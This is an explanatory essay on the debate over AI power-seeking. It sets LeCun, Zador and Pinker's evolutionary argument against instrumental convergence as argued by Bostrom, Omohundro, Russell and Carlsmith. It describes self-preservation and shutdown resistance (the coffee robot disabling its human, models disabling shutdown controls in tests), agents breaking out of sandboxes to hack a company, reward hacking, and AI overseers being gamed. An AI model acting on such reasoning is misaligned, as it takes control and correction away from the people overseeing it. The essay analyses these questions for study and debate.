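# Would AI seek domination only if a drive for dominance were built into it?

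## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some AI researchers think machines will not want power, because that desire comes from evolution and machines did not evolve. Others think sufficiently capable machines will seek power anyway, because it is useful for almost any job they could have.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador presented the evolutionary view to general readers in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. A public debate with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who disagreed, soon followed. LeCun has not changed his position since. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported LeCun's view that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes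 (the sealed-off environments meant to contain them) were leaky. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on the same technology, are deeply worried about AI.

Some of the disagreement is about words. The mathematical paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) opens by noting that some researchers suspect intelligent agents would have an incentive to seek resources and power in pursuit of their objectives, while others point out that such agents need not have human-like power-seeking instincts. These two claims are compatible, because a machine could lack the instinct and still have the incentive.

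### Motive, means and outcome

People who argue about AI and power usually have one of three claims in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

The claim about motive is that an AI has a dominance drive, a motive to gain rank or control over others whether or not the control serves any other goal. The more modest claim about means is that an AI protects itself, or gathers resources such as money, computing time and access to other systems, because these help with whatever else it is doing. The claim about outcome is that an AI dominates, meaning that it takes lasting control away from people, whatever its motive.

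A retired teacher wants to finish a history of her village. She takes her blood-pressure pills because she can't write if she is ill, and she saves up for trips to the county archive. When the electricity company mistakenly threatens to cut off her supply, she rings to object. She is protecting herself, gathering resources and resisting a kind of shutdown, all for the sake of the book. The claim about means is therefore true of her, but the claim about motive is false because she has no wish to rule anyone. The village also keeps control of its affairs. Her behaviour would end in domination only if she had abilities far beyond her neighbours', controlling them helped the book more than leaving them alone, and neither her own values nor the law could stand in the way.

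The motive to dominate is also distinct from the outcome. An animal with a fierce drive for dominance can be too weak to dominate any other. An army of robots that obeys a dictator would be terrible, but it would not be domination by AI, because a person would still command it. LeCun and Zador make the same distinction in Scientific American, where they count weaponised AI among the real dangers but treat it as separate from a takeover by machines.

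Published statements often combine several of these claims. In the subtitle of their article, LeCun and Zador argue that AI did not evolve and so lacks "the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others". But a survival instinct differs from a dominance drive, since a creature may want to survive without caring about rank, and both differ from protecting oneself in order to complete a task. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) separates these ideas, attributing the self-preserving behaviour that recent tests have found in AI agents to goal-directed activity, together with tools and situational awareness, rather than to survival instincts.

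### Goals, rewards and time

A household robot with the job of keeping a kitchen clean is enough to fix the vocabulary.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For a robot that cleans kitchens, a clean kitchen is a final goal and a charged battery is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals. For example, a robot that mows lawns and a robot that looks after children would both do worse with a flat battery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012, listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Turner and colleagues give an example from Atari video games, where staying alive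 helps both a program that aims to complete the game and one that aims only to satisfy its curiosity.

Bostrom hedged the convergence thesis. In a passage that also appears in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he wrote that agents which don't value survival in itself would still, in a fairly broad set of circumstances, "care instrumentally to some degree" about staying in existence, because it helps them reach the goals they do value. It is an open question how broad that set is and how much these agents would care. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, therefore treat convergence as a conditional thesis and cite philosophical work on the opposite tendency, in which agents with different goals settle on different intermediate strategies.

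Power, in this debate, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A robot with keys to every room has more of it than a robot locked in the pantry. Turner and colleagues defined a quantity, POWER, that roughly measures how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have. Shutdown avoidance is any behaviour that makes the agent less likely to be switched off, whatever the cause. A robot that hides from its owner shows it, and so does one that parks carelessly and blocks its own off switch.

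An objective is the function an agent uses to rank outcomes. Engineers write it either as a reward to maximise (a point for each clean plate) or as a penalty to minimise (a point for each plate still dirty). The objective they write may not become the final goal of the machine they train. A robot trained with points for clean plates might come to pursue clean plates or the beep that always sounded when it received the points. As long as the beep and the clean plates go together, we can't tell from its behaviour which one it is pursuing.

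Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with four ingredients. For the robot they might be these:

- States: where the robot stands, how full its battery is and which plates are dirty.
- Actions: wash, carry, or drive to the charger.
- Transition probabilities: the chance of each next state after each action. Lifting a wet plate might leave it whole 99 times in 100 and broken once.
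- Rewards: a number for each state, higher when more plates are clean.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Such a model can represent shutdown as a terminal state, which no action leads out of. A robot with its battery removed stays off, whatever its program would have chosen next.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the model needs a rule for comparing them. The discount rate, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. If the robot collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total that it tries to make as large as possible is

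r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A clean plate ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a clean plate now if γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99. At γ = 0, the best policy is to take the largest reward available at the next step.

The planning horizon is how many steps ahead an agent considers results when it chooses. The agent ignores anything beyond the horizon, whereas discounting only reduces the weight it gives to later results. If the robot plans five steps ahead and its battery will last forty, a trip to the charger means one fewer plate now and brings no benefit within those five steps.

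### Planners and language-model agents

When LeCun says that machines can be safe, he has in mind a design he calls objective-driven AI, which he set out in the slides of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). Its central part is a world model, a learned predictor that estimates what state would follow if a given action were taken in the present state of the world. To choose what to do, the system runs candidate sequences of actions through the world model, computes the costs of the predicted results and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost it can find. A task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. Safeguard terms, which LeCun calls guardrail objectives, penalise harm. They cannot be changed, and they apply to every predicted state along the way as well as the last one. If the household robot had to clear a table, pulling off the cloth with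 everything on it would have a low task cost but a high penalty from the safeguard term for breakages.

The fuller version of the design also contains something like drives. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), part of the cost is "intrinsic", meaning that engineers wire it into the machine and training cannot alter it. It models basic needs such as pain, pleasure and hunger. A second, trainable part, the critic, predicts the future intrinsic cost. LeCun therefore imagines a machine whose designers have picked its basic motives.

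Small working planners of this kind exist. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes one that learns from video images and then performs tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. At each planning step it samples 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, draws new candidates that resemble those, and repeats this up to 30 times. The ranking uses only the distance between the predicted final state and a picture of the goal, both in the model's compressed internal code, with no safeguard term. The planner looks five steps ahead, which cover 25 moments of simulated time. Looking further ahead would take more computing, and prediction errors would accumulate.

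A language-model agent is made differently. Engineers first train a large neural network to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of mostly human writing. They then train it further. In this further training, OLMo-3, an openly published model that Alparslan and colleagues studied, learned to imitate good example answers. It was then tuned towards preferred answers over rejected ones, and then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Finally, developers connect the model to tools so that it can run commands, read the results and decide on the next command.

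A planner evaluates its objective at every decision, and an engineer can read that objective in the program. A language model's reward changes the network during training and is normally not used afterwards, so people must infer any goals the finished agent has from its behaviour or from the inside of the network. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a plain language model also doesn't search through the consequences of its actions. He says some newer systems do search in a primitive way, by producing many candidate answers and having a second network pick the best.

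LeCun's assurances about safety apply to planners. His Harvard slides promise systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and describe language models as uncontrollable. Yet most of the recent experiments test language models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the theory mainly addresses agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one such experiment on language models, *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office-like computing tasks in which a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control, would often help to get the work done. They use the label "instrumentally convergent" only to describe the action and leave open what caused it. So a language model that disables its off switch is only indirect evidence about planners, and it may have done so for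 reasons that have little to do with those Bostrom gives.

### The four positions

LeCun, Zador and the psychologist Steven Pinker hold that the desire to dominate is an evolved trait, which machines built to pursue objectives we choose will lack unless someone builds it in. Russell, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro hold that no such trait is necessary, because a machine with almost any goal, even fetching coffee, cannot achieve it once switched off. A more sceptical group, which includes several philosophers, accepts that some instrumental goals recur but thinks the tendency is too weak, or too dependent on circumstances, to predict domination. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is one of these critics, though according to *The Veto Variable* his analysis still finds some bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. The remaining position is that machines could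 develop a dominance drive without anyone intending it, through the way developers train them or through competition in which the systems that gain power are the ones that last.

The disagreement involves five questions. The first, from biology, is whether dominance in animals and people is a separate drive or a way of getting food, mates and safety that any clever creature might discover. The second is mathematical. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about what most reward functions favour, but people dispute how much these tell us about the few objectives that engineers would actually choose. The third and fourth concern design. They are how far ahead an agent must plan before its own survival affects its choices, and which objectives, with which safeguard terms, would give it a reason to resist shutdown or gather more than its task requires. The fifth is empirical and asks whether the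 agents that companies have already trained do these things, how often, and why.

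## The view that the desire for power is an evolved trait machines will lack

LeCun, Zador and Pinker think that people who fear an AI takeover have confused intelligence with the desire for power. They argue that the two often go together in humans because of how humans evolved, and that machines are being developed differently.

### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador wrote their Scientific American article to rebut a familiar film plot. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew to save itself. In *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. In science fiction, they write, it is now almost a natural law that a clever enough computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling people. They argue against this in four steps.

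1. Intelligence supplies means and not goals. It is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Intelligence helps an animal in the way that horns or claws do, and it no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do.
2. In living things, the instincts to survive and to dominate came from natural selection. Even the simplest organisms have survival and reproduction wired into their nervous systems. Among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to gain rank and so to reproduce, which is why we tend to run intelligence and dominance together.
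3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct.
4. An AI's intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and it will have no wish of its own to take over.

They also cite elephants, orangutans and the effects of testosterone as evidence that dominance and intelligence are separate. They conclude that people are "unlikely" to end up unwittingly under the control of machines, but they don't call it impossible.

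Bostrom agrees with the first step, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is part of why he worries, since a brilliant machine might care only about something worthless. The argument is weakest where it moves from "AI did not evolve a survival instinct" to "AI has only the goals we set". Natural selection is one way to produce such an instinct, but LeCun and Zador don't argue that it is the only way. They also don't discuss instrumental goals, so their argument doesn't cover a machine that protects itself so that it can complete the task we gave it.

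### Pinker's version

Pinker (2015) had made much the same case four years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his answer to a question from the website Edge. He wrote that tales of AI disaster project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and finds it telling that many of the people predicting AI disaster never imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

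In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, from which Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is an extract, Pinker explains why intelligence and the desire for power seem to belong together. Natural selection is a competition, so in human brains reasoning comes bundled with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources". He argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He thinks fearing that superintelligent machines will enslave us makes about as much sense as fearing that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will seize our cattle.

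But Pinker groups together two different kinds of goal. Dominating rivals may well be a primate habit, but amassing resources is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, so a machine could start doing it without inheriting anything from primates.

Pinker, unlike LeCun and Zador, discusses machines that pursue a harmless goal too literally. In his examples, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and one told to make paper clips might turn everything within reach into them. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they depend on designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also depend on a machine that can rewire human brains but can't understand a simple request. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what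 a speaker means.

This fits poorly with Pinker's main argument. If being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could understand that nobody wants the town flooded and still not care. Somebody has to make it care, and Pinker relies on engineers to do that. In the Edge piece he calls it "bizarre" to think that roboticists won't build in safeguards as they go, with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. He expected them to have plenty of time. He joked in 2015 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been, and in 2018 he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence. That expectation has dated badly, since by January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg had made building it a central goal of Meta, as a TIME interviewer pointed out to LeCun, who then worked there.

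### The 2019 debate

LeCun shared the Scientific American article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI with the goal of making money on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with making money. He said he had never seen LeCun address this. Russell then expressed the objection mathematically, describing a Markov decision process in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of shutdown, even though the model contains no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

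Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and people can turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguard terms.
- Only someone "rather incompetent" would leave out a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
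- Even the most intelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack. A virus has almost no intelligence and can still kill a person.
- A second machine, built solely to neutralise the bad one, would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

Only the point about the finished task concerns the robot's motive, and making that point means accepting that the robot has one until the task is done. The other points are about how people could prevent or survive the result.

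Later in the thread, LeCun added that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". His evidence was that orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate. Even if that is true of orangutans, it is hard to see how the claim applies to LeCun's cost-minimising planner. If blocking the off switch lowers the total cost slightly, and no safeguard term penalises it, the planner will block the switch. A weak motive is harmless only when something outweighs it, so the claim seems to depend on the safeguard terms too.

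Zador also questioned whether killing the human is the best solution in Russell's example. A robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, he argued, perhaps from well-armed robots built to protect them. An all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly a natural answer. He suggested that humans think of killing because it is one of their own default solutions, and that it isn't particularly common in nature.

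Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the model as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid, so the force field is itself a failure. Zador gives a decent reason to expect that machines would rarely use violence to protect themselves. But people would have lost control of the robot behind the force field even if it never hurt anyone.

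### From motives to engineering

LeCun and Zador were by now defending two separate claims. The first is that a machine will have no drive for dominance unless someone builds one in. The second is that if a machine does acquire an instrumental reason to resist people or gather power, its designers can easily block it.

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will lead to fatalities, which is true, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" The analogy concedes most of Russell's point, because a car can run someone over without any urge to kill, and pedestrians depend on its brakes. Once LeCun accepts that a machine could have instrumental reasons to resist shutdown, his argument rests mainly on the engineering claim that designers will include safeguards. People would need those safeguards even if he is entirely right that the desire for power is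 an evolved trait machines will lack.

He had serious arguments for the engineering claim. He pointed out that people have been correcting bad objectives for millennia by teaching children and by passing laws for individuals, companies and governments. Laws and schooling can influence a person's motives only from outside, whereas engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. His example was Facebook, his employer at the time, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

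Russell thought the example supported his point. Facebook's platform was not especially clever, but it connected with billions of people for hours every day, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said this would keep happening because there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and because companies have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. LeCun found the Facebook story unremarkable, since people fix bad side effects when they emerge. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine with a bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective that was powerful enough to threaten humanity.

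The convergence thesis is one possible answer to that "somehow". Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, so a machine that foresees a correction may have a reason to prevent it. Facebook's ranking software couldn't foresee an update or obstruct one. The example therefore supports only the undisputed point that people can correct a system that doesn't resist.

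LeCun also wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change. He argued that people created fossil-fuel companies to make a profit, and that those companies then outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them. Bengio suspected that the two sides differed partly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not be if the remaining 0.1% was an existential catastrophe. Bengio also worried that one person, greedy for power, might release a dangerous machine on purpose, a risk that no safeguard term addresses.

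### Defender machines

LeCun also proposed a machine built to stop other machines, which he meant to work even if the safeguards failed. He was confident in it because "specialized machines always beat general ones". Games support this claim. In a discussion with James Manyika about whether human intelligence is general, LeCun mentions that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. But chess has fixed rules and one small board. A rogue AI might break into computers, persuade people to help it or copy itself elsewhere, and a defender ready for all of this would have to be fairly general itself.

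Russell called the proposal "frankly terrifying" when Zador made a version of it, and added that he supposed the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Russell didn't explain his objection, but Bengio did. He said that defensive robots would carry weapons and their objectives could be wrong in the same ways as any other robot's, so people might be worse off with them. LeCun answered that the defenders would be like police rather than an army, with jurisdiction only over AI systems. That would reduce the danger if it worked, but the designers would also have to get the limit on jurisdiction right.

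Bengio also raised the possibility of an AI clever enough to foil people's attempts to set its objectives. LeCun proposed having an equally powerful AI set them, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a GAN (generative adversarial network), one neural network produces fakes while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the real thing. Bengio, who had helped to invent GANs, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the other network keeps improving against it, that network ends up producing only one kind of output. Similarly, a system judged by an AI overseer could learn to satisfy the overseer's quirks.

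In the 2024 TIME interview, LeCun twice summed up the idea as "my good AI against your bad AI". He expected "smarter, good AIs" to take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. His interviewer objected that police and armies would lose their monopoly on force if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons despite the police's legal monopoly. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

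LeCun's argument also changed. In 2019 he said a specialised defender needed only similar computing resources to win every time. In 2024 he said the good AIs had to be smarter, and he wanted "the good guys" to stay ahead by making progress faster. This is a weaker guarantee, since it depends on who is ahead.

### What LeCun has said since 2025

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts" to counter what he sees as its goal to "get more control", as Rogelberg reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun described the proposal as a simplified version of his own objective-driven AI. He did not reply that machines have no such goal. He wanted engineers to give machines the equivalent of animal instincts by hardwiring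 empathy and subservience to humans, along with many low-level rules, such as not swinging an arm around near people while holding a kitchen knife.

So LeCun, too, wants machines to have built-in drives, provided that people choose those drives. If lacking a dominance drive were enough to make a machine safe, nobody would need to hardwire subservience into it.

LeCun is now trying to build such machines at his own company, AMI Labs. The company lists "controllable and safe" among the qualities of the systems it is developing, along with understanding the real world, memory and planning. An EDB Singapore article on the start-up's fundraising in March 2026 quotes him as saying they will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. In *AI for the Real World*, he explained to Gamble, an investor in the company, that an agent is reliable only if it can predict the consequences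 of its actions before it takes them. He said he doesn't understand how people can think of building agents without this ability.

He has a point, because a safeguard term can't penalise a harm that the machine fails to predict. But foresight also gives a machine an instrumental reason to protect itself, because a robot that can't predict its own shutdown has no reason to prevent it. Better world models should therefore make the safeguards both more effective and more necessary.

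LeCun expects people to remain in charge of machines that are better than they are at solving individual problems. He compares future AI systems, in the conversation with Manyika, to doctoral students whose topics a scientist sets, except that students are supposed to become independent eventually. "We will still be their boss," he says, reasoning that people build the tools for their own purposes. This reasoning describes what people intend, and whether the machines would stay under human control again depends on the engineering.

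In the autumn of 2026 he was as confident as ever. He told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that the year's incidents with rogue agents were "totally preventable". He blamed poor human oversight and system design, and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. That diagnosis fits poorly with the engineering claim. In 2019 he had said that people smart enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to omit the safeguards belonged to a "fantasy world". Although he can fairly answer that today's agents are not superintelligent, by his own account some of the companies building the most capable systems have already been careless with precautions he considers basic.

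Some of LeCun's recent reassurances are about AI's limited abilities. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that at a panel in Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He thought that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a more favorable view of fine-tuning than he gave in his Harvard slides. In November, a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reported LeCun's reply that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence.

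This kind of reassurance is temporary, and LeCun would presumably agree, since he told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain. His longer-term argument, which he made at the Seoul panel, is that AI advances step by step in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over. If he is right, engineers will see most failures while they are still small enough to fix.

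## The view that power is useful for almost any goal

Most people who fear that machines will seek power agree with LeCun and Pinker about evolution. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) begins by warning against projecting human motives onto machines. He borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a different evolutionary history would find her attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be much less human than the monster, which evolved and so might care about food, injury and its young. An AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values, but he doesn't think it would be safe.

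### Why unrelated goals call for the same means

Omohundro (2007) made the argument first, in *The Basic AI Drives*, which set out to show that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. When he presented the paper in March 2008, he said that even a chess robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless people designed it very carefully. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), it would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

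Omohundro uses "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which is different from a drive for dominance. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people with all sorts of plans have a reason to fill out a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it.

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. This follows only if the agents notice what is useful to them, which is why he concentrates on superintelligent ones.

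Chess and sand-counting have nothing in common, so they make a fair test of his five examples.

- **Self-preservation.** The chess robot wins no games once someone unplugs it, and the sand-counter counts no sand. Bostrom limits the point to goals that extend into the future. He adds that a program able to copy itself may not need any particular body.
- **Keeping its final goals.** If engineers altered the chess robot so that it also cared about draughts, it would play less chess, which counts as a loss by its present goal. The sand-counter would lose in the same way if it came to care about shells. There are exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win a partner's trust, for instance.
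- **Better thinking.** A better search method wins more games, and a better grasp of statistics gives a more accurate count. But thinking has costs. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.
- **Better technology.** Faster algorithms and better sensors get more chess or more counting out of the same materials, provided that they are worth the cost of developing them.
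- **More resources.** The chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. The sand-counter could use more cameras and more computers.

Bostrom argues that even a tiny goal could lead a machine to seek resources. A machine that has to make 32 paper clips could finish them, check that there are 32, and then keep building equipment to check again, provided that further checking has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do. Each check brings less benefit than the last, so even a small fixed downside to each check would eventually make the machine stop.

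Omohundro also argued that machines would come to pursue their goals single-mindedly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every ticket and never ending up better off. He expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove every such inconsistency, until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and may not bother to remove them.

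They also differ in how much they say about other people's property. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, writes that systems will be motivated to take what others own by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Domination, like trade, is on this list only as a way of getting things. Which method a machine would choose depends on the effort and risk each would involve, and stealing from someone equally strong is usually not worth it. Bostrom accepts that rivals of similar power complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

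### The coffee robot

In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell wrote that a machine's wish to preserve itself is a "logical consequence" of the fact that a dead machine can't achieve its purpose. He said the wish is neither innate nor something people put there.

He put the more exact version to LeCun in 2019. In it, the coffee robot can press a button to switch off the person who might switch it off. If the robot ignores the button, it usually delivers the coffee, but occasionally the person switches it off first. Pressing the button before setting out prevents those failures. Since only coffee counts, pressing is the better plan whenever there is any chance of shutdown, and its advantage grows with that chance.

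Russell called this conclusion "a simple mathematical observation", and he is right, given these assumptions:

- Coffee is the only source of reward, so what happens to the person counts for nothing.
- The person might interrupt the robot before it finishes, and the robot has a way to prevent this.
- Pressing the button costs nothing. It brings no penalty, no retaliation and no delay that matters.
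- The robot knows all this and follows the best policy.

If pressing the button brings a penalty or risk, the robot presses it only when the coffee it expects to save is worth more. LeCun's safeguard terms would add a penalty, and Zador's well-armed protector robots would add a risk of retaliation. Both are good reasons to think a real coffee robot might leave the person alone. But Russell's robot has no survival instinct and still presses the button, so a machine doesn't need to be given one to protect itself. This is why Russell told his opponents in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that arguing there was no need to build in emotions of survival or power was "completely missing the point".

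Omohundro was just as impatient with people who resisted the idea. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could understand the logic and explain it to his friends, while very smart people kept arguing against it.

Still, Russell sometimes claims more than his model supports. In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted during the debate, he said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. But a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off at midnight has no reason to exist after that. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make the same point as LeCun's first reply in 2019, that survival helps the coffee robot only until it has fetched the coffee. They worry more about machines with long-term or very large-scale goals.

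Russell's own remedy is another exception. He proposes a robot that aims to serve human values but is uncertain what they are. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, because it expects a person to press the switch only to prevent something bad. His argument is therefore best read as a warning about machines that optimise a fixed, known objective. In 2019 he said that nearly all AI systems were of this kind.

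### Carlsmith's answer to the evolutionary objection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds directly to LeCun, Zador and Pinker in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He complains that some versions of their objection don't address the convergence argument, which is that power helps with pursuing objectives, so an AI with a problematic objective will by default have an incentive to seek power. The argument doesn't assume that AIs will seek power because humans do, so the incentive would remain even if LeCun and Zador were right about primates.

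Carlsmith's example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned reward for handling objects, but the hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders learned to grab the ramp first and lock it inside with them.

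This shows that training can produce a habit of seizing resources even when nobody directly rewards it. Carlsmith admits that it is unclear how much these agents planned, and that the researchers seem to have set up the world to see whether tool use would emerge. The example is also awkward to use against an evolutionary objection, because the two teams were competing, and Carlsmith himself says that training many agents together may resemble evolution.

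Carlsmith also considers the objection that many intelligent people don't seem to want power; Pinker's example is women. He replies that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few find it worthwhile to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. Most also have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, live under laws and object morally to many ways of getting ahead.

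Carlsmith takes one version of the evolutionary objection more seriously. No one tried to breed power-seeking out of humans, and evolution often favoured it, whereas engineers can deliberately train AI against it. This may not be very hard, since training will presumably penalise any power-seeking that people observe, and it might produce machines that never consider seeking power. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees. People will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved.

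This is close to LeCun's engineering claim, and it seems to me much better than the argument from evolution alone.

Carlsmith doubts, for several reasons, that it will be easy to give an AI the goals its trainers intend. Trainers often have to reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure can teach the wrong goal. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, an AI may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits. Ngo and colleagues add that punishing an AI for seeking power could teach it to seek power discreetly, because power would still help it earn reward.

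If a machine had a bad objective and understood how power would help it, it could avoid seeking power only by rejecting every plan that used this knowledge. Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance", though he accepts that training might produce it easily.

### Harm without a wish to dominate

The orangutans that LeCun cited have lost much of their forest on Borneo and Sumatra to logging and oil-palm plantations. The planters want land and something to sell, not dominance over orangutans. People have displaced many other species in the same way, mostly by turning wild land into fields and pasture, and the animals would have been no better off with farmers who had no desire to dominate them.

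Russell makes a similar point in Scientific American, writing that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the gorillas would probably be wishing they hadn't. Carlsmith thinks such comparisons are suggestive but far from conclusive. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Bostrom's equivalent of the planter is a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove anything that threatened it. Bostrom notes that humans might be a threat and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". The machine might cooperate with people as long as that produced more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, the same goal would lead it to change its behaviour at once.

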